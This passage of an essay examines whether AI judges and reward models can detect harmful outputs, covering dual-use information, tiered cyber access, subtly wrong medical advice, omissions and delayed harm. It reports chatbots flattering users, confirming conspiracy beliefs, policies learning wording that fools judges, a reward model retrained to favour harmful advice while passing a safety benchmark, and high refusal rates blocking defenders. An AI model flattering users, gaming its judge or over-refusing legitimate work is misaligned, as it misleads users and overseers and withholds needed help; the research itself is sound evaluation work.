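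The trial also supports the idea that accuracy makes content more dangerous. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, which limited their help. A novice may not notice such mistakes, while an expert can correct them and use the rest. More accurate models could therefore help novices more, and the models in this trial are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

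A judge in training has to score a single answer rather than eight weeks of access to a model. No trial of practical size could measure the effect of one answer, so gold labels for dual-use harm have to come from expert opinion or a written policy.

### Limited answers make the judge's task easier

OpenAI used to train its models either to help or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show that a model trained this way could respond differently to the same request depending on its wording. An older OpenAI model, o3, gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more bluntly worded request for the same information. Someone with bad intentions could have used either wording.

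For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. Under the policy on wrongdoing, the test is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the user is seeking instructions. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not instructions that someone could follow. If a user openly states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

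This makes the judge's task easier because the level of detail is visible in the text, while the reader's intentions usually aren't. If an answer is vague enough to give to anyone, the judge doesn't need to know who is reading it. The drawback is that a licensed fireworks technician also gets the vague answer. The policy's test is also still counterfactual, because whether an answer lowers a barrier depends on what the reader already has. In practice, the judge checks whether the answer follows written rules and uses that as a proxy for its effects.

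Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real users. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on openly malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the method of safety training. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer in that pair too.

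On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, safe-completion training made the matched model more helpful but no safer than the one trained to refuse. GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3 on these prompts, so much of its safety advantage in biology probably came from other differences between the models. An automated judge considered 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

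All of these verdicts came from other models. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with them, rating 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's. But Yuan and colleagues chose these reviewers for their record on knowledge-work tasks, so many of them may have lacked the expertise to notice a dangerous technical detail. Neither the human ratings nor the model ratings measured whether an answer would help anyone do harm.

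Sorting the prompts also required judgment. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent can be subjective and that their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. When six other judges labelled one set of queries, the share they called dual-use ranged from 14% to 59%.

A vague answer can still be unsafe if the general idea is what an attacker lacks. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares answers to benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Some models gave abstract answers that were still unsafe, and some changed their behaviour when the researchers slightly reworded a prompt.

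### Developers now give different users different answers

Another solution is to find out who the user is. In 2012, both the majority and the minority of the H5N1 board wanted a way to share sensitive findings only with people who legitimately needed them. Wybitul proposes something similar for language models. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the model would refuse to discuss a category until the user had passed the required check, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate.

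OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through a program called Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders access to general models without the usual system-level filters. Its Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including work on exploits. In August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login system:

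| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to how these requests were handled, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model to give a different answer. A judge that scored only the text couldn't have provided the reward for both models, because the same exploit would have to score badly for one and well for the other.

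OpenAI extended this approach when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI initially gave full access to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

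According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from ordinary users it has flagged as potentially high risk. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialized model, to selected Red customers in November.

These arrangements sensibly have the judge decide what kind of information an answer contains, which it can do from the text, and leave a separate process to decide who may have it. But identity checks don't rule out misuse, because an approved employee can misuse a model and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI therefore also monitors how people use Daybreak and requires individual users to have hardware security keys.

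Mistakes in either part hurt legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some honest work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use openly available models with the safeguards removed. If those models are nearly as good, a refusal hinders defenders more than attackers.

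The burden may be smaller in biology. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general chatbot. But this is an average over all users, and a microbiologist would encounter the checks constantly. Researchers in countries without the right certificates might not be able to pass them.

### Lists work for some of the most dangerous content

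A defender of harm judges could reply that the worst content is harmful almost regardless of who reads it. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. A developer can forbid such content for everyone, and the judge then only has to check each answer against a list of what is forbidden. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because its schedules list both controlled compounds and their precursors.

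For chemical weapons, this reply is probably right. The experts who write the list make the difficult judgments in advance, when they have time to consider who needs the information. Even the H5N1 board's majority had something like a list, with one item: it recommended that Fouchier leave out any further information that would allow someone to make a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible between mammals through the air.

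Lists are less useful when the danger is new. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, summarizes objections that Marchant and Pope raised in 2009 to forbidding areas of science. They argued that people can't reliably predict which advances will have harmful uses, and that laws go out of date. A developer can update a list for its chatbot much faster than a government can change a law, but it still has to know what to add. A list written in 2010 couldn't have named the H5N1 mutations, because nobody had found them yet.

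It could have named a broader category, such as research that makes an animal virus spread in new ways. That category would have flagged both papers for review without settling whether to publish them. The board concluded that both revised papers still raised dual-use concerns and recommended publishing them anyway.

The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where some of the most valuable exploits use flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A list can't include flaws that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI can forbid exploits in general, as it does for the public version of Astra, but that also blocks defenders, who need exploits to test their own systems. Lists therefore work best when the dangerous items are few, change slowly and have little legitimate use.

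Training on a list could also lead a policy to include dangerous details that nobody thought to forbid. A judge with a list checks whether an answer complies with it, not whether the answer is harmless. If the reward also increases with helpfulness, as it does for safe completions, the policy would have an incentive to give as much detail as the list allows.

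## Can a judge spot safety advice that is subtly wrong?

Safety advice is usually dangerous because it is wrong or incomplete, unlike dual-use instructions, which are most dangerous when they are right. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack that the pain is only heartburn, the harm comes from the mistake. The answer may contain nothing else to object to, so a judge who can't tell that the advice is wrong can't tell that it is harmful either. In cases like this, a judge has to verify whether the advice is correct in order to verify whether it is harmful, so verifying harm can't be easier.

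Judging harm is easier than judging correctness in one respect, because the judge can ignore harmless mistakes. If a medical answer gives the wrong year for the invention of the stethoscope, only a judge of correctness has to notice. But a judge of harm still has to work out which mistakes are harmful, and that takes medical knowledge too.

### What a judge has to know about heartburn

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians assess chatbots' answers to common health questions. One question was "How do I know if it's heartburn?" OpenAI's GPT-4o listed some signs and wrongly gave the impression that certain sensations were unlikely to come from the heart. The physicians' worst case was a missed heart attack. An answer of this kind might read as follows (the wording is invented):

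> A burning feeling behind the breastbone after a big meal is usually acid reflux. If an antacid eases it, your heart is unlikely to be the cause. Try eating smaller meals, and see your doctor if it hasn't improved in two weeks.

The tone is calm, the first sentence is true, and the answer even recommends seeing a doctor. To reject it, a judge has to know that:

- a heart attack can feel like heartburn and can start after a meal
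- relief from an antacid doesn't rule out a heart attack
- breathlessness, sweating, or pain that spreads to the arm or jaw calls for an ambulance, and the answer mentions none of these
- a heart attack needs treatment within hours, so two weeks is far too long to wait
- the risk depends on the patient's age and medical history, which the model didn't ask about

A judge without this knowledge can rely only on the reassuring tone and the responsible-looking last sentence, which both count in the answer's favour. To be safe, the judge could reject any advice that a symptom can wait. But most people who seem to have heartburn do have it, and sending them all to hospital would also do harm.

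### Judges are less consistent about advice than about violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares how language models judge advice and overt harm. GPT-4o mini responded to 300 queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whether somebody should get a credit card. It also responded to 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The researchers translated the queries and responses from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six models then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

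A consistent judge should give a response the same verdict in every language. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has the same scale as kappa. These are the results for the safety question:

| Judge | Alpha, advice and decisions | Raw agreement | Alpha, violence and similar | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 87% | 0.80 | 95% |
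| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 80% | 0.76 | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 98% | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 99% | 0.75 | 95% |
| Command A | 0.09 | 99% | 0.37 | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 100% | 0.50 | 85% |

Alpha was lower for advice for every judge where the researchers could calculate both figures. But alpha also falls when a judge gives nearly everything the same label. Gemma gave the same verdict across languages 99% of the time, but it labeled almost everything safe, so chance alone would produce about 98% agreement. The low alphas for Gemma, Llama and Command A may therefore mostly reflect how rarely they labeled advice unsafe.

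Gemini and Haiku were less consistent about advice. Lopsided labels can't explain their results, because such labels push raw agreement up, and for these two judges raw agreement fell along with alpha.

Rewording the advice also changed the verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways that kept the facts and overall assessment but varied tone, order or length. Gemini's safety verdicts on these versions agreed only 78% of the time. A policy in training could learn which wording makes the judge rate bad advice as safe.

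The judges agreed even less with one another. For English responses, alpha between judges was 0.60 on violence and −0.04 on advice, slightly worse than chance. Much of the disagreement came from Haiku, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly called the same responses safe. The instructions supported Haiku's reading, since their examples of unsafe content included factual inaccuracy and advice in regulated fields where bad guidance could do damage.

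The study has no gold labels, so it can't show which verdicts were right, and consistency isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same verdict in all six languages, evidently "safe", but it had written those responses itself.

The comparison probably makes overt harm look easier to judge than it is. GPT-4o mini mostly answered the violent queries with refusals or standard disclaimers, so the judges often only had to recognize a refusal, as in the safety prompts of RewardBench 2. The study is therefore better evidence that judges are unreliable on advice than that they are good at spotting violent content.

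### Experts find the problems that users miss

Draelos and colleagues collected 888 answers from four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer judged 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's problematic. They considered between 5% (Claude) and about 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe, meaning that a patient who acted on the answer could come to harm. One chatbot told a mother with herpes that she could give her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could infect the baby. Several answers recommended giving infants water, which can kill them.

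These models are now old, and only one physician rated each question, so we can't tell from the study how often a second physician would have agreed. The physicians' least common complaint was poor writing, a flaw that would have led readers to be careful.

Advice about digital security has similar problems. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts about topics such as hacked accounts, scams and stalking. Experts wrote a scoring rubric for each question. The average score was 82%, but 14% of responses scored below 65%, with a range from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. Meiklejohn and colleagues round the 14% to one in ten, though it is closer to one in seven.

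A low score doesn't always mean a response was harmful, because the rubrics also covered tone and clarity. But some of the advice was plainly dangerous. One model's advice for hiding a location from an abuser was to visit a shop in disguise, since "abusers rarely go to stores midday." Other models' responses described possible location tracking by a stalker as mere intimidation.

In both studies, the people who found these problems had years of training, which people who ask such questions usually lack. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that a 60-year-old man worried about table salt asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then spent three months replacing it with sodium bromide. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported in August 2025 that he ended up in an emergency department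 with paranoia and hallucinations.

The case is weak evidence of what ChatGPT told the man, because the doctors who published it couldn't verify the exchange. But it does show how a judge might miss such a mistake. A statement that bromide can replace chloride could be acceptable for a use such as cleaning but poisonous if applied to diet. The hospital also had trouble recognizing the poisoning. Psychiatric Times (2025) notes that the man's laboratory results had telltale abnormalities, but that these pointed to bromide poisoning only after his long exposure became known.

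### An omission leaves nothing on the page to recognize

The original argument for judges of harm, that they can stop reading at the first harmful passage, doesn't apply when the harm comes from an omission. Suppose a good answer about heartburn includes a warning about pain that spreads to the arm. Deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous, but every remaining sentence is as true and polite as before. To notice the omission, a judge has to work out at least the outline of a complete answer, so evaluation loses much of its supposed advantage over generation.

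Medical advice may also go wrong mainly through omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 realistic cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. They compared the systems' answers with specialists' ratings of what the doctor should and shouldn't do. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

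The 80% figure may be somewhat too high. The automated grader was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the task. But an omission counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that leaving it out could cause severe harm.

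The physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues also found that all four chatbots left out important information in 18% to 22% of answers. Rates of false or outdated content varied much more, with Llama's more than three times Claude's. Perhaps developers had found it easier to train away false statements than omissions, which would make sense if their judges noticed false statements more easily. The study didn't cover how the models were trained.

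There is some direct evidence that automated judges have this weakness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* reports that, in a sample of English and Hindi verdicts, Gemini was better at detecting appropriate content than at noticing omissions. One response put a woman's credit score between 700 and 750 without any warning about the estimate. Gemini called the English version safe but the Hindi version unsafe because the warning was missing. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

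Sometimes the missing information goes beyond the facts of the question. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for health information themselves. In a session on partner violence, a professional objected to advice about setting boundaries because announcing them to an abusive partner could lead to more abuse. The professionals said that a safety plan always comes first and that leaving it out is itself harmful.

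Meiklejohn and colleagues found the same problem with spyware. Most models explained how to remove it without warning that an abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent. A judge who checked each statement in the instructions might find no technical error. Judging harm in such cases requires the knowledge needed to check the instructions and an understanding of how the abuser might react.

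Refusal is also less safe when omissions can cause harm. A policy avoids harm by refusing to help with a bomb, but if it refuses to discuss chest pain, it omits every warning the patient needed. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical adviser who always recommended doing nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than for any model they tested. A refusal differs somewhat from advice to do nothing, because the patient might then call a doctor. Still, a judge that gave full marks for refusing medical questions could be rewarding one of the most dangerous responses.

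### A leading reward model recognized harmful advice every time

Some results suggest that judges can spot subtly harmful advice. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested Skywork's 8B reward model, the overall leader on RewardBench 2, on 799 pairs of answers written by Claude Opus 4.8. The questions covered eight subjects, including medicine, law and home repairs. One answer in each pair gave plausible but harmful advice, and the other gave sound advice with similar length and hedging. The reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs. On the factual prompts of RewardBench 2, it picked the right answer only about 85% of the time.

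This is evidence that a judge can recognize harmful advice, but the advice can't have been very subtle. The sound answers led by an average of 37 points, and even a two-point lead corresponds to 88% confidence. When two sound medical answers differed mainly in politeness, the average gap was about one point. Harmful advice that a model writes on request may be easy for another model to identify, as planted factual errors were in RewardBench 2.

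The same experiment shows that an ordinary safety test can fail to detect a judge that favours bad advice. Puri and Prakash retrained the reward model on 1,000 pairs of financial answers with the harmful one labelled as better. It then preferred harmful advice in 98% of the 799 test pairs, across all eight subjects. Yet its safety score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 96.3 to 89.8, close to Claude Opus 4's score. The retrained model still usually preferred a refusal to compliance, which is enough to score well on the benchmark's safety prompts.

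### Rubrics let experts do the difficult part in advance

Using judges with more expertise, such as doctors, would help, but even doctors leave things out. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 general physicians wrote plans for the specialist cases. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate recommendations that it had shown them, and they still scored below the best models alone. The physicians were writing plans rather than judging them, but a physician who leaves out a recommendation may also not notice when someone else does.

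Specialists can instead write down in advance what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. To build their rubrics, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad options in each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged these into 4,249 with the help of two models. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. All three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options that counted as appropriate or inappropriate.

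Agreement was high, but this excludes the options that the physicians considered uncertain. Rating one specific action is also easier than rating a whole answer. Most of the specialists practised at academic medical centres, so they could share habits that other doctors would question.

With a rubric, the automated judge only has to check whether the answer includes each item, which doesn't require knowing medicine. Models do this well. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely (kappa 0.80) as physicians agreed with each other (0.78). In HelpBench, the automated rater's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 for factual items and 0.78 for items about tone and presentation.

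Rubrics are especially useful for catching omissions. Without a rubric, a missing warning is among the hardest things for a judge to notice, but once an expert has written "mentions pain spreading to the arm", the judge can easily check for it by reading the answer. False statements are harder to cover, because the rubric's writer has to anticipate them. Draelos and colleagues criticize HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, for penalizing only the unsafe statements that clinicians had recorded for each question, when there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". Meiklejohn and colleagues concede that their own rubrics can't cover every misconception.

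None of this makes harm easier to verify than correctness, because a rubric helps with both. Most of the statements that HelpBench's factual rubrics penalize are false, such as a claim that a tool for hiding the use of Tor, an anonymity network, doesn't hide it. A judge who checks for that statement checks both the answer's accuracy and its safety. An answer key likewise helps a judge check the solution to a mathematics problem, and it usually takes much less work to produce. Each HelpBench rubric took two experts, who might consult product documentation or test the software themselves, and it can go out of date when a company changes its menus.

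Training a policy on rubrics could also teach it to mention everything, since each item earns points. Its answers might then include so many warnings that don't apply that the patient can't find the one that does. Draelos and colleagues give the example of a long answer with critical information at the very end. The professionals who spoke to Zhou and colleagues worried that readers take the order of a list as a ranking. HelpBench does penalize poor presentation, but GPT 5.0, which had the highest overall score, still often buried key details. The automated rater also agreed with the experts least on presentation.

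When a question has no rubric, a panel of ordinary models is a cheaper substitute. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, and took the median score for each. The panel flagged 13.4% of the answers to one set of US licensing questions as critical. In all three sets of questions, most critical verdicts came from the category that covers factual errors and incomplete clinical information, so even when asked about harm, the models were mostly assessing correctness.

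They also assessed it very differently. One juror, a small model specialized in programming, gave scores for informational harm that averaged only 40% of the jury's mean. Taking the middle score limits the influence of one or two odd jurors, but it doesn't help if three of the five make the same mistake. For example, the heartburn answer will pass if three jurors treat relief from an antacid as ruling out a heart attack.

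## Can a judge see harm that appears only later?

When medical advice misses a heart attack, the damage comes within hours, and a doctor who reads the advice beforehand can predict it. Other harm takes weeks or months to appear. By then, the judge has scored the answer and the training algorithm has used the score. If an answer pleases the judge but hurts the user six months later, training makes such answers more common.

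Sometimes a single answer causes the harm. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother most of her savings, and it says yes. She may not know for a year whether the advice was bad, but a judge who knows about money could estimate the risk now.

In other cases, the harm comes from a pattern of replies. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot every evening about an argument with her sister, and it always says that Anna was right. Each reply is kind, and on some evenings she really was right. After six months, the sisters no longer speak. A judge who read these replies one at a time might not find any to reject.

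### Shoppers were satisfied until they saw what they had bought

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied bad advice given in a single conversation. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. Each shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or leave. The model has a table of the products' features, but the shopper can't see it and has to ask.

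The researchers scored how much each customer benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

A larger Llama model played the customers and supplied the feedback for training. In one version, it compared conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, it first chose a product and learned whether that product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues call the second version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

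With immediate feedback, one chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers fell to −0.71. At least 71% of the customers must therefore have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, and the average customer would have done better to leave without buying. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18.

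Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and then everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
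| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who saw only those ratings couldn't have told which one was harming its customers. The session took about five minutes, though, and nobody actually bought a television. In real life, a customer might learn the truth weeks later and never connect it with the chatbot.

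### A judge with the product table didn't need to wait

One chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the product table didn't specify its resolution. The customer would discover the problem later, but a judge with the table could have rejected the claim immediately. In this case, checking whether the answer was correct would also have caught the harm.

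Hindsight helps because it changes what the score depends on:

score at the time = expected benefit, given what the judge believes after the conversation

score with hindsight = expected benefit, given what a separate simulation predicts

A chatbot that gives the judge false hopes can raise its first score but not its second, because the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. The simulation can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for lying. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model to simulate the outcomes, customers still benefited, by 0.12 on average.

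But the simulation has to include the outcome that matters. In one example, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the expensive one and would have learned that it had the racks, but not that the cheaper one did. This was another harm by omission, and the simulation did not show it.

The length of the preview matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if people value each later step at γ times the one before, ignoring everything after N steps distorts the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If each step is a month and the preview covers a year, this limit is about 25% when γ is 0.9 and about 88% when γ is 0.99. A one-year preview is therefore a weak guarantee for people who care almost as much about next year as about this one.

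### People rate flattery highly even when it affects their judgment

Flattery is harder to check than a factual claim, such as a television's resolution, because it may contain no false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all the posts chosen, the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases.

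In one of three experiments on the effects of flattering answers, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. After eight turns, those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again, so a reward model fitted to their ratings would probably reward flattery.

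The experiments measured beliefs and intentions right after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone lost a friend. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict and had no reason to apologize. The results therefore show how flattery could damage relationships, but not how often it does.

### Users approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs

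In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million user conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to value judgments or actions that didn't reflect their own values. In one severe pattern, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, often over more than 30 exchanges.

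Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind.

Rare harm is hard to monitor even with a fairly good judge. A judge with the 10% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the invented example at the start would raise about 73 false alarms for every severe case of belief distortion it caught.

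Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me".

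This resembles the drop in ratings once shoppers learned what they had bought. It is weaker evidence because the researchers often identified actions against users' values by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret will give worse ratings. Users who rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, people who believe a falsehood have no reason to give it a low rating, so thumbs-up ratings are poor evidence that a conversation was harmless.

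A preference model did somewhat better than users' ratings would suggest, but not well. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best answer from groups of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its picks did not change substantially as the groups grew, which suggests that its scores barely favored or penalized them on these prompts.

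A judge that scores harmful and harmless answers the same is less dangerous than one that scores harmful answers higher, but training on its scores won't remove the harm. The model that classified the answers was inconsistent, and reinforcement learning could give a different result, as it did for RewardBench 2.

People could also disagree about whether these conversations are harmful. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message may just want help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a real desire to defer, and they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself.

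### A four-week trial found small and mixed effects

Researchers can look for the effects directly with a randomized trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

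The differences between groups were small. People who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but the estimated effect on loneliness was at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The expressive voice had no statistically significant effect on how much people socialized. Personal conversations made people lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones, and these differences shrank and lost statistical significance with longer daily use. All of these estimates may be biased because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which also differed between groups.

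People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better without one.

These results don't rule out serious harm to a few people. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and severe cases like those in the Claude data could easily be too rare to affect the averages. Like the laboratory trial with novices, this trial can't supply gold labels for single answers. Even a label for a whole type of conversation would depend on which outcome was measured, since personal topics were worse for loneliness but better for dependence.

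### OpenAI's tests missed a flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and it is unclear how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI made several changes at once.

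OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI already knew that flattery was a problem. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its written rules for models had a section against it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

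This was a fairly easy case, because the flattery was obvious in the messages themselves. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, long before anyone could have measured an effect on users' relationships. A milder version that users liked just as much might have stayed in place for months.

### Known harms can have visible signs

Once researchers know that a kind of answer does harm later, a judge can look for it immediately. In Anna's case, it can check whether the chatbot ever asks how her sister might see things, without waiting six months to see what happens to them. The preprint of the flattery study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that flattering answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

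OpenAI responded to the failed update in much this way, when it began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block releases over such behavior even if users' ratings looked good. These tests would probably have caught the April update, so for known harms with clear signs, the delay before the harm appears isn't a decisive objection to using a judge.

The signs can still be unreliable, especially if a developer trains on them. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", which a policy could learn to include. A gushing tone would also be an unreliable sign, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgments about as much in neutral, machine-like answers as in warm ones.

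Someone also has to check that the judge recognizes the signs. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

The signs can also cause false alarms. An answer that tells a user exactly what to do may look disempowering, but Sharma and colleagues note that immediate safety should come first when someone is in crisis. Telling that person to reflect on their values could delay help.

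### Unknown harms have to happen before a judge can learn them

If nobody knows that a kind of answer does harm later, the judge has no sign to look for. Simulating the consequences probably won't help either, because the simulation would have to predict an effect that its developers don't know about. If users like the harmful answers, as they liked flattery, training on their approval will make those answers more common before anyone knows to check for them.

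Developers can watch for harm after release, but frequent updates make the cause hard to find. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a harm that took six months to appear would typically show up two or three updates later. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from new models and how much from changes in who used Claude, what they discussed or who left ratings.

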